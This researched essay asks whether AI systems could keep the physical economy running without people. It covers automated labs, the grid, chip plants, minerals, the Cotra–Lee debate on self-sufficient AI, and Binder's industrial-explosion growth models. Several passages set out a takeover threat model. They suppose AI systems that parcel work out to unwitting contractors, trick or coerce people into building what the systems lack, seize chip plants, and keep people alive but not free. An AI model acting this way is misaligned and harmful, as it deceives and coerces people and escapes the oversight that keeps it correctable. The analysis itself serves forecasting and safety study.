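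Interpreting an automated experiment's results can be harder than producing them. In 2023 a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its automated laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous work. The laboratory mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and used X-rays to identify the products. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and argued that the software had misidentified many of the products and that none was new. The robots worked without supervision, but nobody could rely on the results until experts had checked them.

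Language models can now design the experiments too. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a protein, and that Ginkgo's automated laboratory had tested them. Over six rounds, the cost of making the protein fell to 40 percent below the previous best. People still prepared and loaded supplies and supervised the equipment.

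Technicians in these laboratories also clear blockages, recalibrate instruments, remove waste and set up any procedure that the machines can't yet do. Some companies let customers order experiments online, so a system with an account and money wouldn't need its own laboratory. The company would still have to accept the order, and it can check who the customer is and refuse work that looks dangerous.

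### Speed, scale and consent

| Actuator | Time from instruction to action | Reach in late 2026 | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Minutes to days | Almost any task, wherever people live | Each worker's, for as long as the work lasts |
| Connected machinery | Less than a second to minutes | Whole grids and factories, but only for functions already built in | The owner's at the start; operators can withdraw it |
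| Robots | Seconds, after days or months of setup | Millions of industrial arms with narrow jobs, and thousands of humanoids | The owner's, and that of the people who install and repair them |
| Automated laboratories | Hours to weeks for each round | A limited range of experiments at a small number of sites | The laboratory's, and that of its technicians and suppliers |

Connected machinery is the fastest of the four and can affect the most people at once. It also needs the least continuing consent, because an owner who has granted access doesn't have to approve each action. But a system that controlled all of it could do only what the builders had designed the machines to do. It would need people to extend a power line or replace a burnt-out transformer, since robots can't yet do such work reliably outside controlled settings.

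The main protection in this arrangement is that people can refuse, but to do so they have to recognise what they are being asked to take part in. The shop's employees know that Luna is an AI agent and that Andon Labs is behind it. But a contractor who receives an ordinary work order to install a pump may not know who wrote it or what the pump is for. If a system divided a large project among hundreds of such contractors, each could willingly do a harmless job without having agreed to the project as a whole.

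## What an AI system would need in order to run without people

If a contractor unknowingly installs a pump for an AI system, the system still depends on that contractor and on whoever repairs the pump two years later. A system that needed neither of them would have a much more secure hold on the planet. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has tried to define exactly what a system would need to run without people.

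### Cotra's definition

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. A data centre with its own solar panels might run for years after the last person died, but it would not meet this definition if nothing could replace its chips. The systems could make some extra copies at first by using their hardware more efficiently. After that they would have to mine materials, build equipment and generate more power. Eventually they would also need substitutes for materials that ran out, and protection from solar storms and their own industrial pollution.

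Cotra prefers this milestone to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because people interpret that term so differently. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the commentator Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 more or less met this definition. Cotra disagreed, but didn't think the dispute was worth much effort. People who readily say that AGI has already arrived may find it absurd that machines could outlive us by centuries, so asking them about that possibility shows more clearly what they disagree about.

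Her definition depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose an AI system could run a power station by operating robots, but the utilities still employ human crews and own no such robots. If everyone died, the system would probably lose power before it could build any. Cotra considers the dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip plants to automate their work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

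A system that killed everyone before it could run without people would eventually stop running too, because its power and spare parts would run out. If it had long-term goals and understood this dependence, it would have a reason to keep people alive, though not a reason to leave them free. Cotra points out that AI systems might trick or force people into building whatever the systems still lacked.

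### Electricity and cooling

The chips that run a model would overheat within minutes if their cooling stopped, and the cooling needs electricity too. Data centres have backup batteries and diesel generators, but the generators need fuel and maintenance. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) estimates that most backup generators at places such as hospitals would stop within one or two days if nobody looked after them.

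The grid might not last any longer. Una's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* estimates how long North American power stations could keep running, based on many months Una spent in power-station control rooms and on conversations with plant operators. It gives estimates for two situations, one in which everyone disappears at once and one in which some operators remain and have time to prepare.

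| Power station | With nobody at the controls | With operators, but without normal supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many shut down within 12–18 hours | 45–60 days of fuel, or six months or more at reduced output |
| Gas | Pipelines keep their pressure for 1–3 days | Depends on the pipeline, as most plants store little or no gas |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more, until refuelling |
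| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |

Una guesses that with nobody at the controls, most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours, because failing plants would bring down others. The estimate dates from a time when coal supplied about half of US electricity, and coal now supplies less than a fifth. But failures do spread this way. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants went down within hours, even though people were working to contain the failure. Operators isolated part of western New York, which kept its power and later helped restart the rest.

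The last column is the better guide to what an AI system could achieve, because much of the work in a control room is reading instruments and making decisions. When a winter storm left Texas short of power in February 2021, operators had to disconnect customers to keep the grid from collapsing. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 hertz before they had disconnected enough customers. Software could give such orders, perhaps faster. An AI system that took over the control rooms might therefore keep some power stations running for months after everyone had left.

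After that, the system would depend on physical work. Bulldozers push coal onto conveyors, specialised crews refuel reactors, and line workers climb poles after storms. Solar panels with batteries and automatic controls would need no fuel, and National Geographic suggests that a small grid of this kind could run by itself for days, weeks or possibly years. Electricity is also the least concentrated part of the supply chain, since thousands of power stations can produce it. Replacing worn-out equipment would be harder than supplying power.

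### Servers and chip plants

Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, mostly from hardware faults. Software dealt with nearly all of them by restarting the work, often on other machines. A data centre can therefore tolerate many failures without immediate repairs, but it gradually loses capacity. If a tenth of its servers failed each year and nobody replaced them, 59 percent would be left after five years and 12 percent after twenty. This illustration is optimistic because one broken cooling pump or network switch can stop hundreds of working servers. At present, technicians replace the faulty parts, and a handful of mainly Taiwanese companies assemble most new AI servers.

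The chips come from even fewer places. By common estimates, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced processors, and three companies make nearly all the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Turning a blank silicon wafer into finished chips takes about three months and more than a thousand steps. Automated carriers move the wafers between machines, while engineers and technicians maintain the equipment, trace defects and adjust settings. Nobody has published a good estimate of how long such a plant would keep running without these workers.

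Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto wafers, provide the best available clue to what an AI system would need to run without people. The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier. ASML relies on about 5,000 suppliers, and a single German company, Zeiss, makes the mirrors. ASML also services its machines long after selling them. Servicing brings in about 20 percent of its revenue, according to Asia Financial's *ASML Will Not Service Some China Equipment, Outgoing CEO Hints*, and TrendForce reports that ASML keeps its own employees inside Chinese customers' plants.

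A dispute over export controls has led to some estimates of what would happen if this servicing stopped. More than 300 of ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, are thought to be running in China. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would end their maintenance, software updates and spare parts. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that the share of usable chips would start to decline within 12 to 18 months, but gives no source for this figure. Evertiq reported in 2024 that machines that lost their service support would become inoperable from 2025. Parts and service have not been cut off completely, so neither estimate has been properly tested. Both also assume that the chip plants' own engineers would still be at work, and an empty plant would probably fail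 much sooner.

China's efforts to replace these machines show how hard it is to rebuild this part of the chain. Chinese engineers have hundreds of working examples to study and government funding, but China planned to build only five deep ultraviolet machines of its own in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026).

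### Minerals and transport

Chip plants need extremely pure silicon. Manufacturers obtain it by chemically purifying silicon from fairly common quartz, but they melt it at over 1,400 °C in crucibles made of unusually pure quartz. Most of that unusually pure quartz (estimates range from about 70 to 90 percent) comes from mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines in September 2024, but they restarted within weeks, before chip production suffered noticeably. Stocks of crucibles and quartz can cover a short interruption, but crucibles wear out quickly, so a permanent closure would force manufacturers to find another source.

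Robots need motors with strong magnets, which are made with rare earths. China refines about 90 percent of the rare earths used in these magnets. People drill and blast the ore, drive or supervise the trucks that carry it, and run the refineries.

These places are far apart, so somebody has to move the goods between them. ASML needs about 40 freight containers to ship a single extreme ultraviolet machine. A large container ship carries a crew of 20 or more to steer it and maintain its engines, and people still do most of the loading and unloading of trucks. If transport workers stopped, deliveries would stop almost immediately, and each plant could run only until its stocks ran out. Stocks of some equipment can last for years. IO+ reports that Chinese memory-chip makers have bought enough ASML machines in advance to cover three years of expansion. But a stockpile runs out eventually, and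 Cotra's definition requires a population that can keep growing.

### Cotra and Lee on how long it will take

In 2026 Cotra debated this question with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in her January post she wrote that it might arrive within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

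Lee bases his forecast partly on his reporting about self-driving vehicles. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's delivery robots at George Mason University. These boxes on wheels brought people lunch at four miles an hour, and they already worked well, so he expected to see them everywhere soon. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee isn't sure why. He suspects that making them reliable took more engineering than he expected, that people had to maintain them, and that the business wasn't very profitable. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, took years to get from software that handled 99 percent of situations to software it could trust without a driver. It still has to build up its fleet and get permission to operate in each new place. Lee expects similar delays for humanoid robots, and thinks it would take 10 to 20 years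 to get from a prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

Cotra answers that self-driving cars lacked good enough software for most of that time. Like Binder, she suspects that the same is true of humanoids, which companies are already producing in growing numbers. She asks Lee whether he would extrapolate from steady doubling in production, as people do for solar panels and batteries, if everyone agreed that the robot body was good enough. Lee agrees that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it has started, but doubts whether the robots would last.

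A human body can work for decades and heals many of its own injuries. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Suppose a robot breaks down after every 100 hours of work, and another robot needs 20 hours to fix it. A fifth of all robot labour then goes into repairs, not counting the work of making spare parts. If each repair took 100 hours, the robots could do nothing else. A company that employs people can send a broken robot back to the factory and accept the cost, but a self-sufficient population of robots has to supply that labour itself. Lee concedes that frequent breakdowns would matter much less if the systems needed only a thousand robots, because they could keep repairing or replacing them.

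Lee also thinks companies will have little reason to automate the last part of most jobs. Buying a simple machine that does 90 percent of a task, and paying a person to put a box of parts next to it, often costs less than buying a humanoid that could do everything. He expects this to continue until machines do 95 to 99 percent of the work and people do the rest. Cotra hopes general-purpose robots will solve this problem. Language models learned coding, essay writing and history at about the same time because developers trained them on a broad range of text, and she expects robots to learn mining, construction and repair in a similar way. A general-purpose robot might then do the last 1 percent of thousands of jobs that would never justify a special machine.

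They also disagree about tacit knowledge, which is what skilled workers know but have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which setting prevents a particular fault on a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

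Lee questioned whether automating a chip plant would pay that well. It would save the salaries of a few thousand workers, but he doubted that the machines would run much faster without them. Cotra said the main benefit would be more plants, since TSMC isn't expanding fast enough for the demand she expects. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added that companies trying to build chip plants in the United States complain of a shortage of trained workers. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but said the obstacle might be the expertise that is hard to write down.

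China's slow progress with lithography supports Lee's view that machines and manuals are not enough, although AI systems might learn faster than human engineers. His thought experiment is most relevant to a sudden loss of the workforce, such as when an AI system seizes a chip plant without first learning from its engineers. If AI systems instead worked beside the engineers for ten years, they could record every fault and repair while the experts were still there to explain them.

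Cotra also thinks AI systems might not need robots. Highly capable systems might direct people and machines in laboratory research until they had developed tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January post, she imagines AI systems that eventually run inside something like bacteria and build themselves from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Lee grants that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Neither can point to a trend as evidence, and they differ greatly on how much a superior intelligence could discover quickly.

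### How many people the machines would still need

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra expects weaker ones to matter more for policy. One is based on how many people a given population of AI systems still needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, but nobody has counted them.

As a rough comparison, *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper estimate of about 45 million workers needed to keep society functioning in the United States. Farming and health care account for 28 million of them, and non-food industry for about 9 million. A machine economy would need food and hospitals only for its human workers and their families. The estimate covers only one country, and the study looks only at the first three months of a crisis, so it leaves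 out many of the supplies that a chip industry needs over the years.

Automation could greatly reduce the number of people needed. If the systems needed 50 million people today and machines took over 99 percent of the work, the rest would occupy 500,000 people. At 99.99 percent, it would occupy 5,000. This calculation assumes that one person can do the leftover tasks from many jobs, but Lee objects that the tasks are spread across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for ten minutes a day, someone has to live near it. He thinks far more than thousands of people would still be needed and mentioned tens of millions, though he said he would have to think about the exact number.

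The number also depends on how specialised the work is. Experienced grid operators are difficult to replace, according to *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020). During the COVID-19 pandemic, one infection could send a whole control-room shift into quarantine. ALLFED, a research group that plans for disasters, reports that energy organisations without adequate plans could run out of workers within weeks. Utilities in Florida and New York asked essential employees to volunteer to live at work, according to WaterISAC's *Power Companies Implementing Shelter-in-Place during Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020).

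AI systems might be able to replace such experts well before they could replace manual workers. Cotra describes people wearing head cameras and earpieces who follow instructions from an AI system that has all the technical knowledge. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Today, a few hundred specialists at a chip plant can stop production by walking out. If an AI system could guide untrained people through those jobs, it could replace the specialists with anyone willing to follow its instructions.

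The total number of people needed matters for a similar reason. A system that needs tens of millions of people needs a functioning society that feeds, trains and pays them, and it can hardly recruit them all in secret. Once it needs only a few thousand, it could rely on people it had coerced or who wanted it to succeed, and everyone else would have much less leverage over it.

Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, offers another set of milestones, which compare what happens to output when people or machines disappear from a sector:

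- Adequacy: without people, the machines still produce something.
- Parity: losing the AI systems would slow the sector down more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: output would rise if the people left.

Cotra writes that no major sector of the economy has reached adequacy. Tractors have made farming many times more productive, but they would sit idle without people. She thinks AI research may reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She expects the production of AI hardware to follow, because the resulting systems could learn physical skills from much less data.

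To be self-sufficient, the machines would have to replace every essential part at least as fast as those parts wore out. If they could replace 5 percent of their chips each year while 10 percent failed, they would have fewer working chips every year, even though they were still making new ones.

### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee both want to watch how many humanoid robots companies make, what the robots can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. Lee said a rapid rise in cheap, reliable humanoids would suggest he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Cotra would make her forecast later if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years. She would also like a graph of improvements in robotic hands, and to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million.

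The number of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a very low level. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. They warn against relying on this trend, because fast doubling is easier to sustain while the numbers are small. They think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At 10 million a year, making the 100 million robots at the bottom of Lee's range would take another decade, unless production kept growing.

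The main shortage would be of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current production would be enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Building factories that could make 10 million a year would take roughly 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. Making robots to replace human workers would therefore require more workers at first. Denain and Rivière don't account for robots that build robots, which could later reduce the need for people.

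Cotra and Lee would interpret the spread of specialised machines differently. If chip plants and mines automated most of their work with fixed machines, Cotra would see progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee would see people still doing the last 1 percent, as he predicts, and would take the absence of humanoid robots as a sign that people remain essential. Cotra has proposed a study that could help settle the disagreement. It would map every step from mines and power stations to TSMC's plants, record what people and robots do at each one, and repeat the count over time. If the number of people fell from tens of millions to a few million and then stayed there, Lee's view would look much stronger. If it kept falling into the thousands, that would support Cotra's view, whatever kind of robot had caused the fall.

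## How fast an automated industry could grow

The sixth claim in the chain is that the machines' industry would grow until it used a large share of the planet's resources. Machines that could replace their own worn-out parts might instead keep running without people and occupy only a small part of the planet. The world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year and takes more than twenty years to double. Some researchers expect an "industrial explosion", in which automated factories build more automated factories and production doubles every year or faster.

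Their main reason is that industry could then manufacture its own workers. Suppose a country's output is K⁰·⁴ × L⁰·⁶, where K is its stock of machines and L is its number of workers. If the number of workers stays the same, doubling the machines raises output by only 32 percent. Doubling them again costs twice as much and raises output by another 32 percent. But if robots and computers can do the work, the country can double both its machines and its workforce, which doubles output.

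Binder points out that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be of little use without people to staff them. Once industry could also build machines to staff the factories, it could keep putting most of its output into growth without further inventions.

### From directed people to tiny machines

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of industrial growth in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In the first, AI systems guide human workers through each task, as Cotra also imagines, and replan whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the productivity of workers and triple that of organisations. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these factors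 would raise physical output about tenfold.

That figure is probably too high, because twice as many people using the same machines would rarely produce twice as much. Binder gives better management a much smaller role in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts. He cites data in which US plants at the 90th percentile of productivity get roughly 50 percent more output from the same inputs than average plants do. He assumes AI could remove only about a third of such differences, since the rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement error.

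In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers and factories become fully autonomous. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of this stage in two ways. First, US manufacturing has about twice as much physical capital as the value it produces in a year, so it would need about two years to reproduce that capital, or perhaps one year or less if AI managed it better. Second, they start with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and therefore repays its cost in five months. But a growing population of robots also needs new factories, which would be very expensive to build in weeks. Allowing for this, Davidson and Hadshar again estimate a doubling time of about a year, though an appendix gives a more cautious estimate of "a few years".

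Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper to make. From cost trends in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months. After five years and three months there would be 512 times as many robots, and their number would be doubling every six or seven weeks. Growth would accelerate this way only if costs kept falling at the same pace, and if mines and factories became cheaper along with the robots. Davidson and Hadshar call the second condition a big uncertainty.

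The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls it atomically precise manufacturing. Small objects have more surface for their weight, so they can take in material faster, which is one reason small organisms multiply quickly. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks.

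Complicated things can multiply that fast, as rats do, but rats only produce more rats. An industry also has to produce power lines, furnaces and ships, and nobody has designed a tiny machine that could copy itself and then switch to building those. Binder adds that tiny machines would still need batteries if they had to store electricity overnight, and cables if they had to send it across a country.

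Ordinary machines might also multiply faster if they were smaller. An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a machine shop one-fifth the normal size could double in about five weeks, because most industrial processes run faster on smaller parts. Ovens and electric motors are exceptions, and the small shop would eventually have to build full-sized machines.

### How to calculate the fastest possible growth

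Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for factories treats manufacturing as one big machine, but factories also need mines, power stations and roads. Binder includes these using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

Let x be a list of what each sector produces in a year. The matrix A records what each sector uses up per unit of output, such as the ore in a tonne of steel. The matrix B records the capital it needs per unit of yearly output, such as furnaces and buildings. If a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year and the economy grows at rate λ, it has to produce its inputs (Ax), replacements for worn-out capital (δBx) and new capital (λBx). The von Neumann growth rate is the largest λ for which some mix of outputs x satisfies

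x ≥ Ax + (λ + δ)Bx.

An economy with a single sector might use up 0.6 units of its own product for every unit it makes, and need 0.5 units of capital per unit of yearly output. If 10 percent of the capital wears out each year, the condition becomes 1 = 0.6 + (λ + 0.1) × 0.5, which gives λ = 0.7 a year. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is ln 2/λ, or about one year.

With more than one sector, growth also depends on the mix of products. For example, an economy might make only electricity and machines. Making a unit of either takes 0.2 units of electricity. A unit of yearly electricity output requires two machines, a unit of yearly machine output requires half a machine, and nothing wears out. If the economy makes four machines for every unit of electricity, it uses all its electricity and grows at a rate of 1 a year. If it makes equal amounts of both, it wastes 60 percent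 of its electricity and grows at only 0.4 a year, because most of the new machines have to go into power stations.

A computer finds the best mix for hundreds of sectors. The number 1/λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix (I − A − δB)⁻¹B, where I is the identity matrix, and the best mix is the matching eigenvector. Binder's calculation uses a matrix for depreciation instead of a single δ, because vehicles wear out faster than buildings.

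His data come mostly from US government tables for 2017 that divide the economy into 398 sectors. He adds one sector that makes robots and one that runs data centres. In his central case, the economy can grow at a rate of 0.788 a year, doubling in ten or eleven months. This assumes that AI can do every job, that a robot body costs $30,000, and that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match a human brain. It also assumes that factories run around the clock, as in a war, with pauses for maintenance, that the economy reinvests all its output, that new equipment starts working immediately, and that ores don't get worse.

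If plants kept their present hours, the rate would be 0.56. The result doesn't depend much on American data. A coarser calculation, which leaves out the cost of robots and computing, gives rates between 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France, with the United States at 0.54. (Binder sets aside the figures for Britain and Ireland because of problems in their data.)

### Delays, worse ores and consumption

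*The AI Industrial Explosion* then drops some of these assumptions one by one. All rates in this table are for factories that run around the clock, and each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 11 |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 |
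| Equipment takes one month to start working, buildings six | 0.59 | 14 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 |

Construction delays slow an economy more when it is growing quickly, because a half-built factory holds materials that could already be producing something elsewhere. In an economy with one sector that would grow at rate r without delays, a delay of τ years reduces the growth rate to λ, where λ = r × e^(−λτ). With a delay of half a year, λ is about 0.59 if r is 0.8, and about 2.4 if r is 8. Capital that is ten times as productive therefore makes this economy grow only about four times as fast, and faster growth increasingly depends on shorter building times. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

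Mining gets harder as the best ores run out. Copper ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today, and halving this percentage doubles the rock that miners must process per tonne of copper. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would be digging ore with only about 0.15 percent copper and would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne. Below roughly 0.1 percent, the copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming separate minerals, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

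Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses and is far more plentiful. Mining is also such a small part of the economy that Binder expects worse metal ores to lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. Oil is scarcer. Rebuilding everything the world has built so far would bring total extraction to 70 to 80 percent of all recoverable oil, and today's methods couldn't supply enough for an economy five times as large. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

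Consumption reduces growth the most, and its effect is the least certain estimate in the table. To estimate it, Binder uses a standard economic model in which people weigh consumption now against greater wealth later. But competition could raise investment. If two countries of equal size could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large after two years. An AI system that controlled its own industry might have few people to provide for, so 0.59 would be a better estimate of its growth rate than 0.32.

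Some of Binder's assumptions make growth look slower than it might be. In the third part of the series he removes things that only human workers need, such as offices and drivers' cabs. He also allows cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and methods from as early as 1947, when steel mills used more workers and less machinery. Using more labour makes sense if robots are cheap. Together with shorter building times, these changes raise his estimate of the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months. The evidence for cheaper equipment is weak, because the limits on how much the price of each kind could fall are Claude's estimates and are not based on measurements.

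### The first doubling

No country could start growing at these rates now, because none has the right mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts machinery at 1.1 percent of US output today and 17.1 percent in the fastest-growing mix, and construction at 4.7 and 19.5 percent. A country would need more machine tools before it could build the factories that make machines.

Binder modelled this transition and found that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Electricity is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand, so it grows more slowly than machinery or metals. For the four-year estimate, Binder assumed that building delays average half a year and that people save about half of what the economy produces while consuming no less than they do now. With delays of a year and a savings rate of 30 percent, the first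 doubling would take nearly seven years.

These times could be too short, because the calculation starts when AI can already do every job and assumes that a planner directs investment perfectly. Real investors would make mistakes, and the first automated factories would probably take longer to build than later ones. But companies might automate a lot before AI can do everything, which would shorten the transition. Either way, people would have some years in which industry was changing quickly but had not yet grown much.

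### A power supply that pays for itself in ten days

Energy limits growth the most once an economy stops burning fossil fuels. In a later calculation that left out offices and other things only human workers need, Binder found that an economy running on fossil fuels could grow at a rate of 1.15 a year. If it ran on present-day solar panels, the rate fell to 0.48, a doubling time of about 17 months. An earlier estimate gave 0.45 for solar power with four hours of battery storage at costs projected for 2030, but he accepts that a reliable supply would need more storage.

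The reason is the panels' energy payback time, which is how long a panel takes to produce the energy used to build it. Suppose a panel takes 300 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day, so its payback time is 30 days. Even if nothing else limited growth, a power supply made of such panels couldn't grow faster than 1/30 a day, so it would take at least 21 days to double. Today's large solar installations have a payback time of about a year.

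Most of the material in a solar panel is there to protect it outdoors for 25 years. That durability would be wasted in an economy that doubled every few months, because newer panels would soon produce nearly all the power. Binder therefore designed a system to last only one year. Its panels are plastic films weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. Two half-micrometre layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well, generate the electricity. Batteries made mainly of iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry it 1,000 kilometres.

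Building the whole system takes 0.90 megajoules for each watt of average power it delivers. One watt supplies 86,400 joules a day, so the system needs about ten days to deliver the energy used to build it. Most of the construction energy goes into the power lines. Without them, the system would need about four days.

A payback time of ten days would allow the power supply to double in about a week, but only if factories took no energy to build and worked instantly. Normally the energy used to build a factory hardly matters, because it is spread over decades of production. But if the power supply doubled every two weeks, most factories would be only a few weeks old and would have produced little. Including the energy to build them raises the shortest doubling time to 13 days, and including delays in making materials and building plants raises it to about 16.

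This 16-day limit applies only to the energy system. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains and might take much longer to double. Binder calculates that even if energy were free, an economy with today's other technology could grow at only about 1.5 a year, compared with 1.15 when it pays for fossil fuels. A better power supply would let the economy double in weeks only if every other industry improved about as much.

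The design also relies on a kind of perovskite cell that manufacturers don't yet mass-produce and a battery catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours but not yet for a year. Claude helped with the design and estimated how small each factory could be.

Minerals and land would also run short within months. The system would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, roughly five times the world's present power use. Seawater contains more iodine, though, and another design might avoid caesium. Covering all land with solar panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts. If the power supply doubled every 16 days, it would grow from today's level to that level in under five months, so doubling times of weeks couldn't last long on one planet.

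### Chips and scarce parts

Chip-making is the industry most often expected to fall behind. Binder's calculation may understate how hard it is to expand chip-making, because his figures for capital are less detailed than those for inputs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* divides the economy into 398 sectors but groups them into only about 70 broader industries for capital, and gives every sector in a group the same amount of capital per unit of output. It therefore treats a chip plant as needing no more capital per unit of output than an average electronics factory, although chip plants are among the most expensive factories in the world.

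In an online discussion, Binder replied to this concern by arguing that chip plants are only a small share of all capital in an economy that has already adapted to rapid growth. If each plant takes a long time to build, the economy can start more of them earlier. That answer works for steady growth, when the makers of mirrors and lithography machines expand along with everyone else, but less well for the first few years, when new chip plants would still have to wait for ASML and its suppliers. Binder said he hadn't investigated the chip industry in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden within a larger sector. Older kinds of chips, which are easier to make, could relieve the shortage if AI systems could do enough with them.

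Demand for chips is uncertain too. The figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a human brain comes from an estimate whose plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand. In Binder's calculation, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. An economy that doubles every 18 months would still be growing extraordinarily fast, but the slowdown is hard to reconcile with Binder's later statement that such an increase would not affect the growth rate significantly.

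A shortage of something cheap but essential may also not show up in tables of spending. Some equipment for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen needs iridium, and the world produces only seven or eight tonnes of it a year. Dysprosium helps strong magnets work at high temperatures, and miners have to dig up large amounts of other rare earths to get it. The tables include both metals only in the total for mining. Binder examines them separately and finds substitutes, such as another method of splitting water and motors without rare earths. Some substitutes are much worse (ferrite magnets store about a tenth as much energy as rare-earth magnets), and redesigning machines to use them would take time that his growth rates don't include.

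### Economists' doubts

Some economists doubt that growth could stay this fast even if machines could do the work. Samuel Hammond gave several reasons in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), partly in response to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*. In it, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that automation would let labour, capital and ideas all grow along with output, and that growth would accelerate because more ideas would also make labour and capital more productive. Hammond expects AI to cause a faster but temporary burst of growth, and struggles to imagine the economy sustaining 30 percent a year.

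He objects that such models depend on an exact balance. Suppose output is proportional to K^α, where K now includes robots and computers as well as other machines. If α is 1, growth can continue at the same rate forever. If α is slightly less, each new machine adds less than the one before and growth slows, but perhaps too late to make much difference. With α at 0.9, the growth rate halves only after capital has doubled ten times, and by then output is 512 times as large. Returns would have to diminish much more sharply to keep an automated industry small.

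Hammond also cites evidence that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, so the same growth takes ever more research. This is a serious problem for forecasts that rely on continued new ideas, but it doesn't affect Binder's main calculation, which assumes no new technology once AI can replace workers.

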